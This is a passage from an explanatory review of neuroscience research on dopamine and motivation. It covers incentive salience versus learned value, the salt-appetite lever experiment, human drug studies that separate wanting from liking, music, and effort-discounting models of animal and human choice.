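Letting κ be negative would create another problem, because it would reverse the order of the values. If three salt solutions have values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the most disgusting one the best. Adding 2.5 to each gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which preserves their order. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the multiplicative form when a reward becomes more or less attractive, and the additive form when its value changes sign.

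Choosing the form to suit each case makes the model harder to refute, because it can then fit more results. κ must also be specific to one kind of reward. Otherwise a salt appetite would add the same amount to every cue, including cues that predict nothing.

The model distinguishes "wanting" from prediction in a way that can be tested. Zhang's group trained rats with two cues in a row, followed by sugar. Prediction error should be greatest at the earlier cue, which is the first sign that sugar is coming. In the κ equation, a change in state acts on the later cue, because that cue comes just before the sugar. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, doubling κ raises the later cue's value from 1 to 2 and leaves the earlier one's at 0.9. The researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum and found that amphetamine, whether given just before the test or repeatedly a month earlier, selectively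 increased the neurons' response to the later cue.

### A salt cue that rats had learned to avoid

The model's boldest claim is that a repulsive cue can become attractive with no new learning. Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They gave 12 rats at least 50 pairings of a lever and its sound with a squirt of water into the mouth that was three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall preceded sugar water, and a third lever preceded nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

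The experimenters then injected the rats with hormone-like drugs that gave them a salt appetite, a state they had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared with no liquid, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. The first time the salt lever appeared, they approached it and began to sniff, grasp and nibble it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. Five days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

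A learner that stores one value for each cue would still have had a negative value for the salt lever, so it should have avoided the lever at that first meeting. Further presentations without salt would not have made the lever attractive either. Each would have produced a positive prediction error, because the expected bad outcome did not occur, but such errors can only raise the value toward zero. Some theorists suggest that dopamine makes all responses more vigorous, but that would not explain the attraction to the salt lever in particular.

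Twelve rats is a small group, but the change was large and nearly all of them showed it. Mike Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier practice at nibbling the sugar lever may have made the switch easier. In separate rats, they found more Fos, a marker of neural activity, in the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens when the salt lever and the salt appetite occurred together than when the appetite occurred alone. They did not block dopamine, so the experiment doesn't show that the change required it.

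Over 80% of the rats made liking reactions to the lever itself, and the rats also liked the salt when they later received it. The experiment therefore separates "wanting" from learned value, not from liking. In this case the pull was a better guide to benefit than the rats' memories, because they needed salt. According to Zhang and colleagues, drugs can raise κ in the same way, and a person may then feel a strong pull toward something they neither need nor expect to enjoy.

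### How learning theorists reply

Peter Dayan, who helped develop the prediction-error theory, agrees with Berridge in a joint paper that a single stored value can't explain the salt result. They distinguish model-free learning, which stores only values, from model-based learning, which stores what leads to what and works out the value when needed. If the salt lever reminds the rat of saltiness, and not just of something bad, the rat can evaluate saltiness according to its own present state.

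This requires an unusual kind of model, because model-based accounts typically take the value of an outcome from memory, and all the rats' memories of intense salt were unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge therefore suggest that the bodily state acts directly on the predicted taste.

Rats seem unable to adjust immediately to a new bodily state when they choose an action for its outcome. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats did not work harder for sugar water until they had drunk some while thirsty. A new bodily state can therefore change a cue's pull before the animal learns that the reward is now worth working for.

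A cue's effect does not always change as soon as the reward's value does, however. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that sign-tracking persists after the reward loses its value, although *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019) notes a later challenge to this finding. Dayan and Berridge suggest that after long training a cue may bring to mind only "tasty food", which a new aversion to one food would not affect. This is plausible, but a theory that allows both instant change and resistance to change needs a way to predict which will occur.

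*Reward Bases* (2024) presents a simpler fix, in which the learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward, learns each value from its own prediction error, and weights the values by current need. A rat that has learned that one lever predicts a lot of salt then only needs to change the weight on salt from negative to positive. The salt experiment is therefore strong evidence against one fixed value per cue, but not against learning from prediction errors.

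Dopamine recordings also suggest that bodily state affects the response to tastes and cues. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), a salty taste lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below baseline, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar had. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that after rats ate until they were full, a food cue triggered less dopamine release, even before it was paired with food again.

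### What does dopamine signal?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) posed a more radical challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They argue that animals learn by looking backward from a reward to its cause. A cue that precedes rewards more often than chance would predict is probably a cause. In their model, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, such as a reward or a cue that the animal has learned to treat as a cause of reward.

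The two theories usually predict similar dopamine responses, so Jeong's group designed experiments in which their predictions differ. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signaled prediction error, the response should have started high and declined slightly, because the first drops should have been the most surprising. Instead, the response grew in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

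In another experiment, the researchers gave trained mice extra sugar at random times between cues. Sugar still followed every cue, but the dopamine response to the cue fell, and it fell faster than when the sugar stopped altogether. The causal account explains this easily, because many rewards now came without the cue.

Prediction-error theorists can also explain the extra-sugar result. Random rewards make the time before the cue more valuable. If V(now) before the tone in the earlier example rises from 0 to 3, the error at the tone falls from 9 to 6. A group led by Qian tested this explanation by giving mice extra rewards, either unannounced or after a second odor. According to *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026), dopamine and licking in response to the original odor were lower when the extra rewards were unannounced.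 Both conditions included many rewards without the original odor, so Qian's group took the difference as evidence against the backward-looking theory. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that mice may treat the two odors as equivalent, in which case every announced reward would still seem to follow the same cue.

Timing is another problem for standard prediction-error models, in which an animal learns more from more pairings of cue and reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn from each pairing in proportion to the time between rewards. When rewards are ten times as far apart, mice learn about ten times as much from each pairing, so their total learning over a fixed period stays the same. A backward-looking model explains this result.

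Others accept that dopamine signals prediction errors but doubt that these errors concern only value. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue after the reward instead of before it. Inhibiting dopamine neurons during the transition from reward to cue abolished the associations that animals otherwise formed between the two. They concluded that dopamine errors teach animals how events are related, not only how valuable a cue is.

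No theory has yet won general acceptance, but most of this dispute is about how dopamine teaches, while incentive salience is about what dopamine does when a cue appears. Hennig and colleagues offer evidence that dopamine both teaches and affects behavior in the moment. They reanalyzed recordings from mice that licked in anticipation of water after an odor. On the last day of training, when the mice already knew what the odor meant, they still licked more on trials when it evoked more dopamine, with an average correlation of 0.33 across 14 mice. Licking also tended to rise within a quarter of a second after bursts of dopamine between trials, when there was no cue.

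A common cause could produce such correlations between dopamine and licking. For example, both might rise on trials when a mouse smelled the odor more strongly. This can't easily explain the dopamine bursts between trials, but those did not precede more licking in every phase of the experiment. Dopamine alone is also not enough, since exciting dopamine neurons during a cue that never led to reward produced little licking in another laboratory's experiment. In the model that Hennig and colleagues favor, the prediction error both updates the cue's value and directly drives the response, so a burst of dopamine can briefly strengthen the response to a familiar cue even when the animal has learned nothing new about the reward.

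## Do wanting and liking come apart in people?

People, unlike mice, can say what they want and what they enjoy, but it is hard to separate the two using their answers. When a researcher asks someone how much they want a piece of chocolate, the person will probably imagine eating it and base their answer on how much they would enjoy it.

Pool (2016), in *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, calls this forecast expected pleasantness. The paper reviews the methods of human experiments and suggests expected pleasantness as a major reason for their contradictory results. Expected pleasantness belongs to cognitive wanting. It differs from liking because the person has not eaten anything yet. It also differs from "wanting". Stussi and Pool (2022), in *Multicomponential affective processes modulating food-seeking behaviors*, explain that expected pleasantness comes from memories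 of past pleasure, whereas a cue's pull depends on the present state of the body.

The usual questions make this problem worse. According to *Issues in Measuring and Interpreting Human Appetite*, researchers often measure liking by asking "How pleasant would it be to taste some of this food now?" and wanting by asking "How much do you want this food?" Both questions are about food the person hasn't tasted yet. If the answers rise and fall together, the researcher may have measured expected pleasantness twice.

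### Measures that don't rely on asking

Some researchers have tried reaction times instead. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort pictures or words into categories using two keys, and they respond faster when they associate the categories that share a key. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) describes attempts to turn this test of liking into a test of "wanting" by changing the labels, for example to "I want" and "I do not want". The results mostly matched those for liking.

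In a later version of the test, researchers made people thirsty with salty snacks. Each time people correctly pressed the "I want" key for a picture of a drink, they heard a drinking sound and earned a little water to drink later. Heterosexual men took this test with attractive and less attractive faces. On the ordinary test they showed liking for attractive faces of both sexes, but on the new one they showed "wanting" only for the women's. In another study, smokers showed "wanting" for smoking cues and nonsmokers did not, though neither group showed liking for them.

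Effort is a more direct measure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes an experiment by Aharon and colleagues in which heterosexual men rated beautiful male and female faces as equally attractive, but pressed keys more to keep the female faces on the screen. But rating a face as attractive is different from enjoying the sight of it. If the men enjoyed looking at the female faces more, their effort matched their pleasure. The same doubt applies to the reaction-time test with faces. To test liking properly, researchers have to give people a reward and measure their response to it.

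### Blocking dopamine and opioids

In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (2020), Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues adapted the rat experiments for people. Of their 131 healthy volunteers, 42 took a pill containing amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 dopamine receptors. Another 44 took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 45 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which pill.

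The rewards were sweet milk with varying amounts of chocolate flavor, and slow or fast caresses on the forearm from an experimenter of the same sex. Each volunteer first ranked three versions of each reward. At the start of each trial, volunteers were told they could win either their first or second choice, and they rated how much they wanted it. Then they squeezed a handgrip. The closer they came to their strongest squeeze, the better their chance of getting the announced reward instead of their third choice. After receiving a reward, they rated how much they liked it.

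Electrodes recorded activity in the corrugator, the muscle that pulls the eyebrows into a frown, and the zygomaticus, which pulls the mouth into a smile. These recordings replaced the gapes and tongue protrusions measured in the rats.

Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting or liking. A statistical comparison strongly favored a model with no drug effect for liking, but favored it by only about two to one for wanting, so a small effect on wanting remains possible.

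Both drugs reduced the effort people made for food. Average grip force, measured against each person's maximum, was 80 on placebo, 75 on amisulpride and 74 on naltrexone. Grip force did not differ clearly between the groups when the reward was touch. Both drugs also made the frown muscle more active when the experimenters announced a food reward.

The drugs' effects seemed to differ only when the reward arrived. On placebo, volunteers' smile muscles were more active for rewards they rated more highly. This relationship almost disappeared on amisulpride and reversed on naltrexone. Korb and colleagues interpret the reversal as a loss of pleasure, which fits animal experiments in which opioid blockers reduced liking reactions to preferred foods.

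This is the study's most direct evidence on whether liking depends on opioids and not dopamine, but it is weak. The overall interaction between drug and liking was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.09), although a separate Bayesian analysis supported a difference between naltrexone and placebo. Amisulpride fell between placebo and naltrexone and did not differ reliably from either, so the experiment doesn't show that the two drugs affect smiling differently. Naltrexone reduced the tendency to smile more at better-liked rewards, but it did not reduce smiling overall.

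Another problem is that people's ratings may disagree with their facial reactions, which can't happen with rats because they don't give ratings. Volunteers on naltrexone rated their rewards as highly as everyone else did, but the drug may have reduced their facial reactions. Whether the experiment suggests that naltrexone reduces liking therefore depends on whether liking means the facial reaction or the pleasure people report.

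The null results for amisulpride are also hard to interpret. The dose, 400 milligrams, is near the bottom of the range that reduces dopamine signaling, and doses below about 300 milligrams can increase it. Korb and colleagues also acknowledge that their groups were too small to detect small effects.

### A cue for chocolate

Four years earlier, Weber, Beck-Schimmer and colleagues gave 121 volunteers the same drugs at the same doses, or a placebo (*Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity*, 2016). They tested for Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, the extra work that a reward cue prompts. The volunteers learned to press a button for M&M's. Separately, they learned that one cue always came with an M&M and another never did. In the final test, each cue appeared twice, for ten seconds each time, and pressing the button no longer earned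 M&M's.

On placebo, people pressed more when the chocolate cue appeared. Both drugs reduced this effect, and on amisulpride there was no reliable increase. Yet the drug groups reported as much desire for M&M's as the placebo group, both before and after the task. They also learned the task equally well and pressed just as fast during training, so the drugs had not simply slowed them down. Both drugs did lower people's mood, which might have contributed to the weaker response to the cue.

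This is good evidence that a drug can weaken a cue's effect on behavior without changing reported desire. It doesn't show that this effect is separate from liking, because nobody received chocolate during the test and Weber and colleagues compared the pressing with ratings of desire, not enjoyment.

Earlier on the same day, the same volunteers had rated how much they wanted and liked 40 household items, such as batteries and candles, while in a brain scanner. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (Soutschek, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports the ratings of 116 of these volunteers. On a ten-point scale, people on naltrexone wanted the items less than people on placebo did (4.5 against 4.9), but both groups liked them equally (5.2). Amisulpride had no reliable effect on either rating.

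Soutschek and colleagues had expected naltrexone to lower ratings of both wanting and liking, and amisulpride to lower wanting. Naltrexone's effect on wanting fits the animal evidence, since opioids make rats eat more even at brain sites where they don't increase liking. Its lack of effect on liking is less informative, because the volunteers rated pictures of items such as candles while not using them, and these ratings may have little to do with pleasure. The researchers also had no ratings from before the pill, so the groups may have differed from the start.

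Amisulpride didn't change the wanting ratings, which is harder to explain because the drug reduced cue-triggered pressing in the same people. The rating task began one hour after they took the pill, and the pressing task began about three hours after. Soutschek and colleagues can't tell whether the results differed because of the timing or the type of measure.

Across the three studies, whether a drug had an effect depended more on the measure than on the drug:

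| Measure | Study | Dopamine blocker | Opioid blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip force for food | Korb and colleagues | Lower | Lower |
| Cue-triggered pressing | Weber and colleagues | Lower | Lower |
| Rated wanting, milk and touch | Korb and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Rated desire for M&M's | Weber and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Rated wanting, household items | Soutschek and colleagues | No clear change | Lower |
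| Rated liking, milk and touch | Korb and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Rated liking, household items | Soutschek and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Smiling more at better-liked rewards | Korb and colleagues | No clear change | Possibly reversed |

Both drugs reduced both measures of work, but only one of the ten comparisons involving ratings showed a change. This could be because people rate a reward partly by how pleasant they expect it to be from memory, which a pill taken one or three hours earlier is unlikely to alter. Ratings may also be too crude to pick up small effects.

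### Less dopamine, but normal sweetness

Other human studies did find changes in ratings. Robinson and Berridge cite several in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a reward, but not how much they said they liked it. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, describes the same pattern for food, cocaine and heroin. Soutschek and colleagues, however, say that drug studies using ratings have found weak effects or none. The type of reward may explain some of this disagreement. People rating their desire for more cocaine or food probably feel a stronger desire than people rating a picture of batteries.

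People with Parkinson's disease are a rough human counterpart to the rats without dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that patients gave normal liking ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic toward these and other rewards. *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior* likewise concludes that patients find sugar solutions as pleasant as other people do, and adds that patients may even crave sweets more.

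The results are not entirely consistent. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference* describes one study that found no difference between patients and controls, and another that found no overall difference but did find one for the sweetest solutions. Loas, Duru and colleagues (2014), in *Hedonic Deficits in Parkinson's Disease*, count a reduced ability to feel pleasure among the symptoms of the disease and consider it underdiagnosed. Patients might enjoy a milkshake normally and still get less pleasure from other things.

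The comparison with rats is also inexact. Parkinson's disease mainly damages the substantia nigra, so patients usually keep far more of their mesolimbic dopamine than Berridge's rats did. Most also take drugs that boost dopamine signaling and can cause compulsive gambling or shopping. Normal ratings from these patients show that sweetness can stay pleasant after a substantial loss of dopamine, but they don't show whether it would stay pleasant after a nearly complete loss.

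Stimulating dopamine receptors does not seem to make sweet things more pleasant either. In *Enhanced Taste Recognition Following Subacute Treatment*, 40 healthy volunteers took a placebo or pramipexole, a drug that activates D2 and D3 receptors, for about two weeks. The pramipexole group got better at recognizing tastes. Their ratings of pleasantness and disgust seemed blunted, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for nausea, a side effect of the drug.

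### Music

Research on music provides the clearest evidence that dopamine has a role in human pleasure. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people three treatments in separate sessions: levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo. Because everyone took all three, differences between people could not be mistaken for effects of the drugs.

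Compared with placebo, levodopa increased both people's pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both. People were also more willing to spend money on music after taking levodopa than after taking risperidone, according to Recerca Sant Pau, a research institute in Barcelona. Risperidone also affects serotonin receptors, but that can't explain why levodopa had the opposite effect.

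This may differ from the results for sugar because musical pleasure depends more on anticipation. A listener waits for the next phrase or the return of the chorus, so a drug that increases "wanting" for what comes next could make the whole experience more enjoyable. If so, "wanting" is part of the pleasure of music and can't be fully separated from it. Ferreri and colleagues suggest that dopamine may play different or additional roles in abstract pleasures. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (2026) cites recent evidence that mu opioid receptors also play a prominent role in the response to pleasurable music.

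The experiment had 27 participants and needs repeating on a larger scale. But reported pleasure changed both when dopamine went up and when it went down, so the result is hard to dismiss as chance.

### Wanting a prize more and liking it less

Rolls argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine. Experiments without drugs therefore matter because they can show whether wanting and liking separate in everyday life.

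In *Lusting while loathing*, Litt, Khan and Shiv (2010) studied what happens when people fail to get something they hoped for. In their first experiment, people who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were more likely to trade it away when they eventually got it. In the second, people who did not receive an expected reward became more likely to choose an item that resembled it, but rated that item less favorably. The pattern was strongest in people who generally feel emotions less intensely.

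The psychologist Agnes Moors suggests another explanation for such cases in *Dissociations registered in different behavioral channels may point at conflicting wantings* (2014). People may have two conflicting wants, each with its own liking. Someone who has lost a prize might want and enjoy the satisfaction of getting it after all, while caring little for the prize itself. It would make sense for that person to pay for the prize and then trade it away. This explanation works less well for the second experiment, since choosing a similar item doesn't undo the original loss, though it might still be a consolation.

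Whichever explanation is right, anyone who saw only the bids would have wrongly concluded that the people who missed out valued having the prize most.

Weber, Kahnt and colleagues (2018), in *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, tried something similar with the household items. Twenty-eight people rated how much they wanted and liked each item, won half of the items in a game, and then rated them all again. Wanting fell only for the items they had won, and liking fell only for the items they had lost. The fall in wanting may only reflect how people use the word "want", since it is odd to say that you want something you already have.

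When Soutschek and colleagues repeated the game with their larger group, people again came to like the lost items less, but this time their wanting did not differ reliably between won and lost items.

Stress may also separate wanting from liking. Meissner and colleagues cite an experiment in which it increased people's "wanting" for sweet rewards but not their liking.

### How strong is the human evidence?

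In the two studies of household items, ratings of wanting and liking correlated at 0.71 and 0.79, so each accounted for roughly 50 to 60% of the variation in the other. This suggests that what people want is a good but imperfect guide to what they like, though both ratings probably draw on how pleasant people expect an item to be, which would raise the correlation. The link between how strongly a cue makes people want something and how much they then enjoy it could be considerably weaker.

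Brain scans offer some further support for the distinction. Stussi and Pool describe a high-resolution study of food rewards in which cue-triggered effort correlated with activity in a part of the ventral striatum that resembles the core of the rat's nucleus accumbens. Pleasure correlated with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and in a part of the ventral striatum that resembles the shell of the rat's nucleus accumbens, where rats have an opioid hotspot. This matches the animal anatomy well, although a scan can't show that the activity causes the effort or the pleasure.

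There is fairly good evidence in people that how strongly a cue motivates them can change while their stated desire stays the same, and that people with less dopamine can still enjoy sweet tastes. The evidence that dopamine affects only wanting and opioids only liking is much weaker, because naltrexone reduced effort as much as amisulpride did and the music experiment linked dopamine to pleasure. A stronger test would measure cue-triggered effort and pleasure during consumption in the same people, using several doses of each drug and rewards other than food.

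## What does willingness to work for a reward measure?

When volunteers squeezed a handgrip for chocolate milk or pressed a button at a chocolate cue, the researchers treated the work as a sign of motivation. John Salamone, a neuroscientist at the University of Connecticut, developed the best-known tests of this kind, in which rats choose between a better meal that takes work and a worse one that takes little or none. A rat that settles for the worse meal may be less motivated, but it may also have lost its appetite, its strength or its ability to tell the two meals apart.

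### Climbing and pressing for food

Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, describe a T-shaped maze with four food pellets in one arm and two in the other. The four-pellet arm has a vertical barrier, so a rat has to climb to get the larger meal. Healthy rats usually climb. Rats with little dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, or given a dopamine antagonist, more often take the two pellets.

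Without the barrier, the same rats mostly choose the four pellets, so they can still tell four from two and remember where each meal is. If the barrier stays but the other arm is empty, dopamine-depleted rats climb over and eat, so they are strong enough to get past it. When both arms had a barrier, the dopamine antagonist haloperidol did not change which arm mice chose.

These controls leave open the possibility that every pellet had become less valuable to the rat. If each were half as valuable, the rat would still prefer four to two, and it would still climb if the alternative was nothing, but two extra pellets might no longer be worth the climb.

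Salamone's other main task addresses this better. A rat can press a lever five times for each pellet of a food it prefers, or eat free lab chow in the chamber. Normally it presses for most of its food and eats little chow. On low to moderate doses of a dopamine antagonist, it presses much less and eats much more chow. Rats that have eaten beforehand cut down on both, and several kinds of appetite suppressant reduce pressing without increasing chow intake. When both foods are free, the low doses change neither how much the rats eat nor which food they prefer. A general loss of appetite therefore can't explain why rats on the drug switch to chow.

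A version with sugar water also tested liking. Rats could press seven times for a strong solution or drink a weaker one for free. Tetrabenazine, a drug that depletes dopamine, shifted them toward the weaker solution. The same doses did not change their preference when both solutions were free, or reduce their facial liking reactions to sugar, so the rats worked less for something they apparently liked as much as before.

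Many researchers instead use a progressive ratio schedule, in which each reward takes more lever presses than the last. The animal's break point is where it gives up, and some treat this as a measure of how rewarding the reward is. But rats can also work less for pellets that are no worse than before. Salamone and colleagues point out that rats reach a lower break point when the lever is higher up, and press much less when there is free chow in the chamber.

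The details of the task can reverse a drug's effect. Almeida-Correa, Wesemann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort, timing and choice*, found that amphetamine reduced rats' pressing in the standard five-press task. When they required eight presses, added a 30-second wait between trials and used a light to signal the start of each trial, amphetamine increased pressing. Another drug that raises dopamine, GBR-12909, increased responding in mice only when free chow was available. A change in pressing on one task is therefore weak evidence about motivation in general.

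### Effort as a price

Researchers describe these choices with a formula for effort discounting, the fall in a reward's value to a chooser as the work needed to get it rises:

SV = R − kE²

SV is the subjective value of the option, R is the value of the reward, E is the effort required, and k is the weight this person gives to effort. Because E is squared, each additional unit of effort lowers the subjective value by more than the one before. In *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making*, Erfanian Abdoust, Froböse and colleagues (2024) compared four formulas and found that one of this form best fitted people's choices about physical effort.

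Suppose the reward is worth 4 and takes 2 units of effort, and a free alternative is worth 2. If k is 0.3, the effortful option is worth 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.8, so the person works for it. If k is 0.6, it is worth 4 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6, and the person takes the free option. The reward is worth 4 in both cases, so the refusal does not show that the person had stopped caring about it.

The person might also refuse because the reward matters less to them. We can represent this by multiplying R by a weight b while keeping k at 0.3. If b falls from 1 to 0.5, the effortful option is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1.2 = 0.8 and the free one is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the person again takes the free option. Halving b has the same effect as doubling k, because k and b affect the choice only through their ratio.

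This makes it hard to choose between the two theories of dopamine that *Putting desire on a budget* contrasts. In the theory of incentive salience, dopamine makes the reward and its cues more attractive, which corresponds to a higher b. Salamone argues that dopamine makes an animal less sensitive to the effort needed to get the reward, which corresponds to a lower k. Both theories predict that an animal with more dopamine will work harder.

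Salamone and Berridge disagree about what a lack of dopamine impairs. Salamone thinks it impairs activation, the ability to get going and keep working. A rat with too little dopamine still seeks food, but chooses the easier way to get it. Berridge thinks the lack of dopamine weakens the pull of the reward itself. The rat's continued interest in chow seems to favor Salamone, but a hungry rat may need only a weak pull to eat food that is right in front of it.

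### Grip-force choices in people

Experiments with people can vary payment and effort separately over many trials, which helps to estimate the effect of each. Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues gave 62 healthy volunteers haloperidol, biperiden and a placebo in separate sessions. Biperiden blocks a receptor for acetylcholine, a transmitter that often opposes dopamine in the striatum. On each trial, volunteers chose between a small payment for a weak squeeze of a handgrip and a larger payment for a stronger one, then had to hold the squeeze for at least a second. The experimenters set the required force relative to each person's maximum.

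Volunteers chose the harder option on 79.2% of trials on placebo, 74.3% on haloperidol and 82.0% on biperiden. In the fitted model, haloperidol raised k and biperiden lowered it, although the 95% range for each change just included zero. Haloperidol also made people's choices less consistent with the values the model assigned to the options, which makes the higher k harder to interpret. Together, the two changes could mean that the money mattered less and the effort mattered about as much as before. A separate analysis found that people chose the harder option less often on haloperidol, but found no reliable change in their response to payment or effort alone.

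The same volunteers also chose between money now and more money later, and haloperidol made them less sensitive to the delay. This counts against the idea that blocking dopamine makes people less willing to put up with drawbacks of every kind, including delay. The "energization" account described in *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* makes roughly that prediction.

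Another dopamine blocker did not change people's willingness to work. Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, gave 23 people sulpiride and 19 a placebo. The volunteers learned which of two symbols was more likely to win. Choosing one symbol took a firm squeeze, while the other took almost no effort. Sulpiride did not alter their preference between high and low effort. Effort affected how quickly people learned from wins and losses on placebo, but not on sulpiride. With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a shift of five percentage points like the one haloperidol produced. Sulpiride's effect on learning suggests another complication, which is that past effort can influence how much reward people come to expect.

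A study of people with Parkinson's disease provides some evidence that dopamine affects the benefit side. In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025) tested 31 Parkinson's patients with depression, 31 Parkinson's patients without it, 34 people with depression but not Parkinson's, and 29 healthy people. Participants accepted or rejected 80 offers of money in return for physical effort. Each offer showed a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples, which stood for the money, and required 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the person's maximum grip strength. Most of the Parkinson's patients did this twice, once on their usual dopamine medication and once after at least ten hours without it.

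Patients with both Parkinson's and depression responded less to larger payments than any other group did, but their sensitivity to effort was not reliably different. Medication increased the response to larger payments in patients without depression, but not in those with it. It did not reliably change sensitivity to effort in either group, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

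This looks more like a change in b than in k. But "reward sensitivity" in this study means how much more often people accept an offer when it pays more. Costello and colleagues did not measure how much the patients enjoyed the money, so a patient who is barely more likely to accept a better-paid offer may still enjoy being paid more.

### Does dopamine respond to reward or to effort?

Recordings from animals also suggest that dopamine has more to do with the reward than with the effort needed to get it. Walton and Bouret (2019), in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?*, describe an experiment in which rats could earn one pellet for 16 lever presses. The alternative was either four pellets for the same work or one pellet for only two presses. The two improvements had similar effects on the rats' preferences and speed, but different effects on dopamine release in the accumbens.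 A cue for four pellets consistently produced more release than the cue for one pellet after 16 presses. A cue for less work had a much smaller effect, which was no longer reliable after long training.

In a related experiment, rats chose between a small reward for little work and a large reward for more work. When the large reward took so many presses that the rats preferred the small one, the cue for the large reward still often produced more dopamine. In one study of monkeys, 47% of the dopamine neurons responded to the size of an upcoming reward, and only 13% to the effort it would take.

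So the burst of dopamine at a cue does not represent the value of an option minus the effort it requires, and an observer could not predict the animals' choices from it alone. This fits incentive salience well. But it doesn't refute Salamone, whose evidence concerns what animals do when they lack dopamine. A signal of the potential reward may still be what motivates a rat to climb the barrier.

It is also unclear what "effort" includes. Walton and Bouret note that climbing a barrier probably uses very little of a rat's energy. They also report that depleting accumbens dopamine makes rats avoid barriers and long runs of lever presses, but has little effect on their choices between actions that need different amounts of force. The human grip tasks vary force, so they may not measure the same thing as the rat tasks. Mental effort may also differ from physical effort. In *Neurochemical drivers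 of effort*, Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison in which reduced dopamine signaling made rats less willing to do physical work but not mental work, though they suspect the difference partly reflects how researchers tested the two.

### How fast to work

An animal also has to decide how quickly to act. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modeled this decision, which Salamone's choice tasks mostly leave out. Acting fast takes more exertion, but acting slowly uses up time in which the animal could have been earning other rewards. In their model, the cost that depends on speed is:

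cost = Cᵥ/τ + R̄τ

Here τ (tau) is the time the animal takes over an action, Cᵥ is how costly it is to hurry, and R̄ is the average reward per second, after subtracting the costs of earning it. The first term falls as the animal slows down and the second rises. When pace doesn't affect what the animal can do next, as when it earns food by a set number of presses, the total is lowest at:

τ = √(Cᵥ/R̄)

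If Cᵥ is 4 and R̄ is 1, the best time is 2 seconds, at a cost of 2 + 2 = 4. Taking either 1 second or 4 seconds would cost 5. If R̄ rises to 4, the best time falls to 1 second.

Niv and colleagues propose that the slowly changing background level of dopamine signals the average reward rate, R̄, so a rat with less dopamine acts as though its time were worth less. They simulated dopamine depletion by cutting R̄ by 60%, which makes the best time to spend on each press about 58% longer. The simulated rats pressed less, especially when each pellet took many presses, as real dopamine-depleted rats do. In the model, depletion slows every press, but the effect is hard to see when one press earns a pellet because the rat spends most of the session eating. Salamone had instead taken this pattern as evidence that dopamine matters more when work is harder.

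The model doesn't explain the barrier choice so easily. If a rat's time is worth less, it should still climb for the larger meal, only more slowly. Niv and colleagues suggest that the choice changes through learning, because the drug or lesion also weakens the brief bursts of dopamine that teach the rat how good each meal is. In a version of the maze with four pellets against one, halving the signals for both meals would reduce the difference between them from three pellets to one and a half, which might not justify the climb. If learning does explain the change, the rat should still climb on its first trial after losing dopamine and switch to the smaller meal only over the next few trials.

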